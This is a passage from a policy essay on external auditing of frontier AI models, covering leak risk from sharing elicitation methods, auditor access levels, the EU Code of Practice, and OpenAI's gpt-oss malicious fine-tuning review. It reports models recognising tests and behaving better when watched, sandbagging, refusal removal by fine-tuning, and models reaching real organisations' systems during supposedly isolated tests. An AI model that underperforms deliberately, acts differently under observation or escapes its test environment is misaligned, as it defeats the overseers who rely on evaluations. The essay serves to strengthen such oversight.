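Now suppose that each person who learns the method has a 0.5% chance of leaking it within a year, whatever the others do. With *n* people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^*n*. Dividing the 1.5% benefit by this chance gives the harm a leak would have to cause for the costs and benefits to balance:

| People with access | Chance of a leak in a year | Break-even harm from a leak, as a share of *H* |
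|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | about 60% |
| 20 | 9.5% | about 16% |
| 50 | 22% | about 7% |
| 500 | 92% | about 1.6% |

Sharing elicitation methods with 5 people is worthwhile unless a leak would do at least 60% as much harm as releasing a dangerous model by mistake. If 50 people have access, that threshold falls to 7%.

The number of people who could have access therefore depends on which part of the elicitation package is shared. A leaked description of general techniques would probably do far less than 7% of the harm of a mistaken release, so a developer could show it to 50 people. Stolen helpful-only weights might do more harm than the mistaken release, because a developer can withdraw a model it hosts but not a stolen copy. On these numbers, even 5 people would be too many to give the weights to.

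The formula treats leaks as independent, but one leak can make another more likely. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, relaying reporting by Bloomberg, describes how a small group reached a restricted Anthropic model in 2026 through a worker at one of the company's contractors. The group reportedly guessed the model's online location from details exposed in an earlier breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers. Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, a Greek news report, quotes the company as saying that it was investigating possible access through a third party's systems and had seen no sign of an effect on its own systems.

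A shared weakness can raise or lower the estimated chance of a leak. If the whole 0.5% risk for each of 50 people came from one server that held all their files, the total chance of a leak would be 0.5%, not 22%. More plausibly, the server adds its own risk, such as a 5% chance of a breach each year. The total then rises to about 7% for 5 people and 26% for 50, and the break-even harm falls to about 20% and 6% of *H*. For the small group, securing the server then matters more than removing people, because cutting the group from 5 to 3 would lower the total risk by only about one percentage point.

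The risk of a leak also grows over time, because people remember a method after their access ends. Over three years, a group of 5 people has about a 7% chance of leaking it. If they examined only one model, the break-even harm drops to about 21% of *H*. If they examine a new model each year, the benefit grows along with the risk, and the break-even harm stays close to 60% of *H*.

Other people may leak the method too. If 100 of the developer's employees know it and are each as likely to leak it as an auditor, the chance of a leak is already 39% a year. Adding 5 auditors raises that chance by about 1.5 percentage points rather than 2.5, because an employee might have leaked the method anyway. The break-even harm then rises to about 100% of *H*.

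The improvement from 40% to 70% is the hardest number to defend. Charnock and colleagues argue that greater access can reduce false negatives, where tests miss dangerous capabilities, but the effect will vary with the auditor and the model. Finding a dangerous capability prevents harm only if the developer responds. If it responds half the time, the benefit halves, and so do all the break-even figures in the table. The calculation also leaves out harm from the testing itself. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Claude models reached the systems of three real organisations during tests that should have been isolated.

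Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators are unlikely to leak information and that developers can probably manage the security risks. They suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the problems, since companies often commission outside assessments that no law requires. This is weak support for wider access, because a company that volunteers for an assessment presumably expects to gain from the access it has chosen to give, which may be much narrower than what the auditor needs.

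### Secrecy as protection and as cover

A developer deciding for itself how much to share would probably share too little, because it bears the commercial loss if a method reaches a competitor, while much of the harm from a model wrongly judged safe falls on other people.

The public still has an interest in keeping elicitation methods secret. Bostrom uses the term "enemy hazard" for the risk that information will make an actual or potential enemy stronger, and elicitation methods for weapons-related tasks fit that description well. If an audit is too shallow, the developer can commission a better one, provided nothing has gone wrong in the meantime, but it cannot undo a leak. When a single successful attack could kill a great many people, even a small chance of helping an attacker may outweigh the benefit of much better testing.

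Bostrom also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, and so gives them personal reasons to see publication as dangerous. Bostrom himself writes that "secrecy breeds corruption" and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders say their dealings must stay hidden.

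A developer with a powerful elicitation method may refuse to share it with auditors because attackers could use it. A developer that barely tried to elicit dangerous capabilities has little that attackers would want, but it may also refuse, to hide its poor testing. Both can say that disclosure would be unsafe, and an outsider who sees only the final score cannot tell whether that is true.

Developers have a strong safety case for withholding expert demonstrations in weapons-related biology or transcripts of successful runs. The case is much weaker for withholding the number of attempts, the token budget, the hours that specialists spent, or whether the developer fine-tuned the model. These facts show how hard the developer tried and would save an attacker very little work. They still carry some risk, because someone who learns that costly fine-tuning produced a large gain also learns that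 it is worth paying for. That risk is a reason to share them with an auditor in confidence rather than publish them, but hardly a reason to withhold them from the auditor.

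## Levels of access for auditors who run their own tests

An auditor who tests a model directly depends on the developer for access to the model, information about it and time. Charnock and colleagues treat these as separate aspects of access because a developer can provide plenty of one and little of another. An auditor can learn little from full documentation with only three days to read it, or from three months with a model that refuses every relevant question.

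With black-box access, the auditor sends requests to the model and reads its replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and some ability to adjust them. White-box access lets the auditor view and adjust the internals without restriction.

The information disclosed to auditors covers the training data, the set-up in which the developer will deploy the model, its safeguards, and the developer's own evaluations, including its elicitation methods. Charnock and colleagues grade disclosure as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For evaluations, minimal disclosure means assertions without supporting evidence. For example, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Substantial disclosure adds a description of the methods, with sample sizes and confidence intervals. Comprehensive disclosure means full reports, including thresholds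 and transcripts.

### AL1, AL2 and AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine these aspects into three access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
| What the auditor can do | Query the model, including helpful-only and earlier versions; read its reasoning; switch filters off | Also fine-tune it, change how it selects words and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also view and change its internal states and set the objective for further training |
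| What the developer shares about its own evaluations | Assertions | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes in capability, where release depends on the results |

At AL1, an auditor can try better prompts, add tools and scaffolds, run the model many times and, if the developer's usage limits allow it, raise the token budget. With a helpful-only model and the filters off, these tests give a fair idea of what an attacker could get by prompting alone. The raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, helps the auditor tell whether the model is refusing a task or can't do it.

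An auditor at AL1 cannot tell how much more the model could do after further training. Hofstätter and colleagues could recover the coding skill of their more resistant models only by fine-tuning, so an auditor at AL1 would have missed it. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The main new risk is that harmful answers, and perhaps ways around the safeguards, could leak from the auditor.

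AL2 lets auditors fine-tune the model on data they choose. They can train it on the test task itself, the step that worked in Taylor and colleagues' contest. They can also read how the developer elicited the model's abilities and try any methods the developer left out.

The token probabilities available at AL2 let auditors avoid many repeated tests. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and grey-box access can include the logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose an auditor wants to know how likely a model is to give a particular ten-token answer. If the model gives each token in turn a probability of 50%, the probability of the whole answer is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. The auditor can calculate this from one request or a few. Without the probabilities, they would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. The method works best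 for short, fixed answers. A model can succeed at a long hacking task in many different ways, so the auditor still has to run the task repeatedly.

An auditor at AL2 still cannot read the transcripts of the developer's own runs and must trust the description of them. At this level, the auditor's training data and the altered model also need protection. The model's output probabilities may reveal its size and architecture, which are trade secrets.

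AL3 adds gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model would change its output. Auditors can use them to search for whatever triggers a dangerous behaviour instead of guessing at prompts. They can also check the developer's transcripts for errors. Little about the model is hidden at this level, although auditors may lack the skill or time to interpret what they see. The greatest new risk is theft, because someone with activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights.

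Charnock and colleagues expect AL3 to give the most accurate results, but their evidence comes from models with public weights. In January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. White-box methods also do not always elicit more capability. Activation steering, for example, failed on Hofstätter and colleagues' multiple-choice questions.

The levels also don't fully match their descriptions. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as "minimal information", but it includes the architecture and performance of the safety filters, which counts as substantial on their own scale. They also say AL1 leaves too little time to design new tests, but they give it at least 20 business days, which they elsewhere treat as enough.

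They write that evaluators with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses. Evaluators don't have time to build scaffolds for the model or repeat failed tests, so they rely on public benchmarks and existing prompts. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time, as access to the probabilities does, but one kind of access cannot fully replace another. Even an auditor with the complete training data would find it very hard to detect a backdoor by querying the model.

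### Depth of access and degree of hazard

A developer can offer a helpful-only model through black-box access, and Charnock and colleagues include one at AL1. Such a model gives harmful help to anyone who asks, so the depth of access and the degree of hazard are different scales:

| | Model with its safeguards | Helpful-only model, filters off |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Little more than the public will get | Harmful help on request |
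| View of some internals | Mainly a risk to trade secrets | Harmful help and a risk to trade secrets |
| Copy of the weights | A thief can train the refusals out | A thief can misuse it at once |

If a developer based its security checks only on how deeply an auditor can look into a model, it would apply its lightest checks to people with shallow access to a model without safeguards, which is one of its most dangerous. An access agreement needs to state separately how deep the auditor's access is and which safeguards the developer has removed.

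### Where the elicitation method belongs

Hurel and colleagues sort access by the kind of material an auditor can reach. Each kind supports a different part of an audit:

| Type of access | What it covers | Main use in elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Query and inference | Answers, reasoning and refusals | Prompting and repeated attempts |
| Model internals (read) | Activations, weights and architecture | Looking for abilities that the answers do not reveal |
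| Model internals (write) | Changes to weights, activations or safety controls | Fine-tuning and steering |
| Configuration | System prompts and environment settings | Checking whether an instruction caused a refusal |
| Training and evaluation data | Datasets, results, methods and threat models | Learning what the developer tried |
| Environment and scaffolding | Code execution, network access and filters | Letting the model work in steps with tools |
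| Computing infrastructure | Servers, hardware and networks | Little, unless the auditor runs the model |

Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of training data separately from those of evaluation data and results. The developer's elicitation method belongs with the evaluation data, along with test results and threat models, which describe the attackers a developer expects and how they might cause harm. The split is useful because training data would help a competitor build a similar model, while an attacker would learn from evaluation findings what the model can do and where its defences are weak.

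Some parts of an elicitation method fall under headings other than "evaluation data". The software that let the model act in steps counts as scaffolding, and the examples used for fine-tuning may count as training data. A developer could therefore hand over its evaluation data without the tools and examples that produced the results, so an auditor should ask for these by name.

Hurel and colleagues borrow the labels AL1 to AL3 but define them differently. They place the raw chain of thought and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model) at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both at AL1. A developer and an auditor who agree on "AL1" may therefore expect different levels of access.

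### The case for deeper access

Much of the argument for deeper access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and others. As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions influence which ones they choose. They may also misjudge what caused an answer because they do not know how the developer built the model. Casper and his co-authors called for white-box access, along with information about training and safety filters. Casper later co-wrote the taxonomy with Charnock, so the two works do not independently support each other.

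Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, adds the newer reason that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the company's o3 model. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being in a test. In a separate comparison, inserting such remarks was followed by a fall from 24.5% to 18.6%.

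A model can also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated recognition, so reading the chain of thought would have missed most of it. When Anthropic dampened the internal signals linked to recognising a test, in this model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

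Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and the model's activations. If a developer can make a model less likely to recognize tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, outside evaluators should have as much access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators do not need it.

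These findings concern deception, so they do not show that models hide knowledge of biology or hacking. They matter for dangerous capability tests mainly because of sandbagging, since a model has to recognise a test to underperform on it deliberately. The o3 experiment also required only the ability to edit the model's reasoning, which is much less than white-box access. Anthropic's measurements are better evidence for giving auditors access to a model's internals. Apollo Research advises evaluators to assume that recognition always affects black-box results, but the measured rates do not establish this, and Apollo has an interest in the matter because it conducts such evaluations. Its proposal for equal access is the easiest to defend, since the developer has already built the tools and judged them worth using.

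### Developers' objections

Developers worry that outsiders could steal a model or reverse-engineer it. Evaluators who work for several companies might also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can provide access through interfaces that keep the weights on the developers' own servers, require confidentiality agreements, and set accounts to expire.

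Restricting auditors to black-box access would not remove the risk of theft, because a competitor can train a replica on a model's answers. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through large-scale automated querying. Any developer that sells access to its model already runs this risk with its customers. A vetted auditor who queries the same model adds little to that risk, although giving auditors access to activations and gradients would expose much more.

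The other main objection is staff time. Someone has to set up the access, supervise it and answer the auditors' questions, and a long evaluation can delay a release. The developer may also change the model during the evaluation, so the auditors test a different version from the one the public gets. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and following common standards, so that the parties spend less time negotiating terms.

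These replies partly conflict, because the measures that prevent theft also take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies may lack people with the right experience. A large developer can hire more staff more easily than it can stop improving a model for a month while outsiders test it. An auditor could instead start with an earlier version and repeat the most important tests on the final one. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for leading developers.

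### What evaluators have received

In practice, time has been the scarcest of the three. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Elsewhere they say one week, both for that model and for Claude Sonnet 4.) They found no company that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. In 2026, SecureBio still had only four business days with GPT-6 Astra.

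Evaluators have done better on model access. SecureBio had access to a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol with the biological filters off, which covered two of the main items at AL1. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further with the British and American government institutes, giving them several versions of their safety filters, the filters' scores, design details and a record of known weaknesses.

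Companies have also offered individual parts of AL2 at various times, including fine-tuning, control over how the model selects words, and its output probabilities. A company that once offered one of these has not necessarily given any single auditor the whole level. Anthropic itself did the most revealing work on models' internals in 2026, on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

The information companies give auditors is harder to compare because companies follow no common practice. Hurel and colleagues cite a British government paper from September 2025, which found that evaluators "struggle to access the information they need". It attributed this to commercial sensitivity, security and privacy risks, and the lack of established ways to share information.

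### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns some of these choices into commitments. Developers of the most capable models can choose to rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, but signing it does not prove that they comply.

Signatories commit to having qualified external evaluators test a model as part of the full risk assessment before release. The tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer must give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources:

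- Access includes, as appropriate, the model's activations, gradients and chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Information includes, as appropriate, the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results.
- Time must be sufficient to design, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what suits most risks and methods, so this is not a fixed minimum.
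- Other resources include enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineering help to find software faults or refusals that lower the scores artificially.

The commitment to provide the version with the fewest safeguards includes a helpful-only model "if it exists", so a developer that has never made one can offer a version that still refuses some requests. But the Code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which must at least match what the relevant malicious actors could achieve. If those actors could remove the refusals by fine-tuning, tests on a model that still refuses would not meet this requirement.

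The Code does not list the developer's elicitation method among the information for external evaluators, although "past model evaluation results" could be read to include it. But before release, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes how it elicited the model's abilities and scored the tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office may therefore learn more about the method than the external evaluators do.

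Under one of the two exceptions, a developer can go ahead without external evaluators if it searched for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception applies when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which the developer either released before the Code's publication in July 2025 or has already put through the full risk assessment. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm in question. The new model must also score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk. Because the developer runs these benchmarks itself, weak elicitation could exempt a model from the outside tests that might have revealed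 the problem. The Code reduces this danger by requiring a wide safety margin for measurement errors.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models also applies. Samwald and colleagues allow a developer to select fewer evaluators and set stricter security for the version with the fewest safeguards, so the terms of access reflect its hazard as well as its depth.

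The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers, including three in China, against these provisions.

### How the Code relates to the three levels

The Code leaves much to the judgement of what is "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues explain that this can mean three different standards, which they match to their access levels:

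| Term in the Code | Meaning | Access level |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | What developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks | AL1 |
| State of the art | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice | AL2 |
| More innovative | Techniques beyond the state of the art | AL3 |

They consider AL1 the minimum signatories must provide, but caution that meeting "best practice" or even "state of the art" may not be enough to comply. They class AL2 as state of the art because companies have already provided parts of it, and AL3 as innovative because they knew of no company that had given outsiders white-box access.

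Apollo Research starts from what evaluators need and reaches a different answer. It considers white-box access the appropriate state of the art for tests of loss of control, and wants governments to issue guidelines that say so. The Code's text allows both readings, since it mentions activations and gradients but only "as appropriate". If regulators define the state of the art by what companies already do, companies can keep the standard low by offering little access. Regulators who rely instead on what evaluators would like may demand methods that nobody has yet tried safely on a closed model. For dangerous capabilities, the experiments on concealed abilities strongly support giving auditors fine-tuning access, but provide weaker support for full access to the internals.

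Evaluators have also proposed their own minimum conditions in the AEF-1 standard (2025), by Conrad Stosz and others. Charnock and colleagues report that it calls for enough technical access to assess the characteristics being evaluated. It recommends that evaluators receive system prompts, information about training, the developer's existing evaluation results and known weaknesses, where relevant. It also recommends that they be able to fine-tune a model if its users can. This is a sensible minimum, because an auditor without fine-tuning would have weaker tools than a customer. But the fine-tuning recommendation doesn't cover closed models that customers can't fine-tune, even though someone who stole the weights could.

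Under the Code, the developer still selects the external evaluators and controls their access. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include access to models, apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission can therefore seek to evaluate a model itself when it doubts a developer's results, and the AI Office can ask signatories for more samples from the tests that produced those results.

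## Reviewing a developer's elicitation method without repeating it

An auditor who cannot fine-tune a model may still be able to judge how well the developer fine-tuned it. In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments, and the reviewer reads the method and the evidence, asks questions and recommends changes. The developer decides which recommendations to follow.

The Frontier Model Forum treats methodology review as a form of confirmation. It wants reviewers to check whether a test measures the ability it is meant to. For example, "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text, may test real hacking skill or mostly puzzle-solving. Reviewers also look for tasks and levels of user skill that the tests leave out, and examine the scoring and statistics. They need the test specifications, the scoring rules and the reasons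 for the design, preferably while the developer can still change the design.

The Forum acknowledges that such a review cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the tests. If a software fault cut short half the attempts, the written method would look just as sound. Transcripts can expose some of these faults, so reviewers should ask for them too.

### Why a developer would choose a review

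The best-documented review concerns gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Because OpenAI could not recall the weights after release, it wanted to know beforehand how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model by fine-tuning it.

Finding out the worst case required large-scale training. OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise for this, so outsiders working separately would probably have learned little. It thought their time was better spent checking OpenAI's work. A review also costs less. OpenAI had in mind an attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million, and each outside team repeating the work at that scale would have needed a similar sum.

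A review also lets the developer keep the altered model private, but the transcripts and training data details it shares are still sensitive.

A review examines the developer's own procedure, which an outside test leaves unchecked. This is a better reason to review a method than the cost of repeating it or outsiders' lack of infrastructure, since a developer could supply the computing power and let outsiders choose the training. The EU's Code of Practice already expects signatories to give evaluators computing power and engineering help. OpenAI hopes to use reviews more widely where outsiders cannot practically run the tests themselves. But if the developer alone decides what is practical, it could offer a review to avoid giving deeper access.

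### What OpenAI tested

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's study of malicious fine-tuning. In this procedure, researchers train a model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what an attacker could achieve. They removed the model's refusals and then tried to maximise its abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

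Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, could collect specialist data and had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without the model.

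Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others.

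The gains in cybersecurity were small enough to be due to chance. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools. No version could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

Wallace and colleagues also tried several other ways to improve the hacking results, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an attacker trying them on a live system would probably attract attention.

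OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The company also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because several releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

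### What the reviewers saw and recommended

OpenAI requested reviews of the method from METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has co-written studies of AI agents that exploit software flaws. According to METR, the reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and test transcripts from o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had fine-tuned in a similar way. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that they had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors.

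OpenAI then took the reviewers' comments into account when it ran its experiments on gpt-oss. Commenting before these experiments gave the reviewers a chance to influence them, but they had to judge the method from its use on a different model.

OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and would improve elicitation or add evaluations. The recommendations also had to be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

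The limit of 14 business days favoured changes that OpenAI could make before the release, but it may have excluded some of the most valuable changes. Wallace and colleagues list small and incomplete training sets among the study's limitations, and say that building better ones requires careful work by specialists. Commissioning a large new set could easily have taken longer than the limit allowed.

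METR made 17 recommendations, six of which it considered highly urgent. By its own count, OpenAI implemented eight:

| Type of recommendation | High urgency: implemented | All: implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI therefore did more to strengthen its elicitation than to widen the range of tests. METR describes only the six urgent recommendations in detail, so readers cannot judge how much the four evaluations OpenAI left out would have added.

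Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. The earlier o3 model had beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so METR thought ProtocolQA might largely decide whether a model counted as High.

METR asked OpenAI to check the ProtocolQA test for faults and to fine-tune the model on material closer to it. An earlier version of the test had overstated how well models performed, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training data on errors in protocols. Reviewers who run no tests themselves can still help improve one if the developer is willing to rerun it.

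METR also asked for refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, so that readers could distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability. It requested results at increasing amounts of computing power per question as well. On one biology test, Wallace and colleagues had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer. Adding more copies did not raise the score. This is useful evidence about one inexpensive method, but little evidence about others.

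### Why the counts differ

METR writes that, according to OpenAI's model card, the company incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations. The card does not give that figure, and METR's own table shows eight. OpenAI reports combined totals for all three reviewers, who made 22 recommendations. It acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

The extra item is probably METR's request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI lists clarifying its criteria among the changes it made. METR counts the request as only partly addressed, because OpenAI still had not published the score or expert baseline a model would have to exceed. Counting it as implemented would raise METR's total from eight to nine, but neither document confirms this explanation.

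The other totals are also inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. But if METR made six of the 12 urgent ones, the other reviewers made the remaining six, which is more than their total. METR and OpenAI must have grouped or labelled some recommendations differently.

OpenAI explained why it had rejected three urgent recommendations. One reviewer had proposed using stronger scaffolding in all the evaluations, with the model making several attempts and keeping the best. OpenAI replied that it had already tried this in part and expected little further gain from repeating all the evaluations. It may have been right, but a reviewer without access to the model could not test that prediction.

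### How far the review supports OpenAI's conclusion

OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was below High because the fine-tuned model performed no better overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The conclusion follows if both claims are correct and the tests measure the relevant abilities.

The review mainly supports the second step. Three outside parties examined the method, and METR found that OpenAI had carried out all four of its urgent recommendations on elicitation. The review therefore makes it less likely that OpenAI overlooked an obvious way to make the model more dangerous. But METR assessed the changes by reading the published paper, so its assessment does not show that the final runs went as described.

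SecureBio provided more direct evidence by testing the fine-tuned model, separately from the review, with question sets, longer biological tasks and manual attempts to elicit harmful help. OpenAI reports that the model generally did better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 but was less reliable than o3. On SecureBio's four question sets alone, Wallace and colleagues found that it did about as well as o3. These tests showed what the model could do after OpenAI's training, but not whether better training would have made it more capable. Neither OpenAI document reports similar outside testing in cybersecurity.

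The study did not cover attackers with more resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then releases the new weights, which others could misuse. Such an actor might not need much more money than the attacker in the study. According to OpenAI, training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million Nvidia H100 hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum. The estimate leaves out staff, data and failed runs, but it suggests that expertise may limit attackers more than the price of computing does.

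The first step of the argument depends on a threshold that OpenAI has not disclosed. The model card reports that every model scored above 63% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, which was the 80th percentile for individual experts with PhDs. None exceeded 80%, the experts' score when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question. A model could therefore count as better or worse than experts, depending on which baseline OpenAI used.

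When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability, meaning thresholds set before the tests. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the registration procedure. OpenAI also describes its thresholds as indicative, which leaves room for judgement after seeing the results. METR suggests that developers could show thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation that uses them. Reviewers could then check that a developer had not changed its thresholds after seeing the scores.

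The gpt-oss review also involved a method that OpenAI was willing to describe publicly. Wallace and colleagues published only a general account and withheld the altered weights, judging that the value of openness outweighed the help the account would give attackers. METR could then compare the paper with its own recommendations. If a method were too dangerous to publish, reviewers would have to return to the developer's confidential records to check the changes, and the public would have to trust the reviewers. The gpt-oss case offers no evidence of how well that would work.

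### When the auditor has only the developer's word

METR could not inspect OpenAI's thresholds, so it relied on the company's statement that they existed. An attestation is a developer's formal statement that a fact is true, given to an auditor who cannot check it. It can cover matters the developer refuses to show or that would take too long to check, but it is weaker evidence than a methodology review.

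METR used such statements in its evaluation of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to a new "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities were not misleading. METR's evaluation of a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, says that for both models METR relied partly on what OpenAI told it about expected capabilities, the pressures in training, elicitation, and the tools and opportunities available to the model.

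For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of OpenAI's statements, three of which bear directly on elicitation:

- OpenAI had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.
- It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities in the model.
- It knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results.

METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It assessed whether AI systems might soon automate AI research or operate independently of humans, and did not cover help with weapons or other misuse.

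As METR summarizes it, the statement about elicitation techniques does not cover techniques that give a moderate improvement, which could still take a model past a threshold. It also does not cover techniques that nobody at OpenAI has tried. A developer that had put little effort into elicitation could honestly make the same statement, because it would know of few techniques to share.

An auditor can sometimes test part of an attestation. METR tested whether the model would perform better with Codex, OpenAI's own software for running it on programming tasks, than with METR's scaffold. The model appeared to do much worse with Codex. It completed half of the tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours 40 minutes when using METR's scaffold, but reached that success rate with Codex only on tasks that would take less than an hour. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks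 were not identical. The result is consistent with OpenAI's statement, but this kind of check cannot reveal an internal tool that METR does not know about.

In the gpt-oss review, METR could question the method and ask for better training data, whereas an attestation gives the auditor nothing to improve. The auditor may also never discover an honest mistake in the statement. But an attestation requires few resources and reveals almost nothing useful to an attacker. It also puts the developer's claim on record, which matters most if a false statement would have legal or commercial consequences.

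Attestations were still in use in June 2026. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) updated answers to a risk questionnaire. It also provided a guide to setting up the Codex software, the model's raw chain of thought, and a version of the model that METR calls "railfree". This is a better use of attestation because the auditor can test some things directly and needs the developer's word only for the rest.

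Developers could also make their attestations more specific by including the less sensitive facts about their elicitation, such as the token budget, the hours specialists spent and the largest gain from any method. In the earlier invented example, the developer reported a score of 48% against a threshold of 60%. If it attested that the 48% included a gain of only two points from fine-tuning on the test task, an auditor would learn much more than from a promise that it had shared every technique known to make a drastic difference.

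## Securing the places and systems where auditors test

During an audit, the model usually stays on the developer's servers, and the auditor reaches it through an interface. The tasks, tools and practice networks used in the test may run on the auditor's machines or on those of a specialist firm. A weakness in any of these places could leak a dangerous answer. In 2026, such weaknesses also allowed several models under test to break into the systems of real organisations.

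### One hazardous test from start to finish

An auditor might test how much a helpful-only model improves at planning dangerous laboratory work after fine-tuning on expert demonstrations. The model, the demonstrations and the transcripts could all help an attacker. For outside testing, Hurel and colleagues recommend technical controls built into the systems, procedural controls that staff carry out, and contractual controls that bind both organisations.

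The first step is a contract that sets out what the auditor may do, for how long, and how quickly each side must report a breach. Hurel and colleagues want the auditor to pass a security assessment before it gets access. They also suggest that the auditor be required to report any dangerous capability it finds to the developer within a fixed number of hours, and that the contract protect good-faith research from legal claims.

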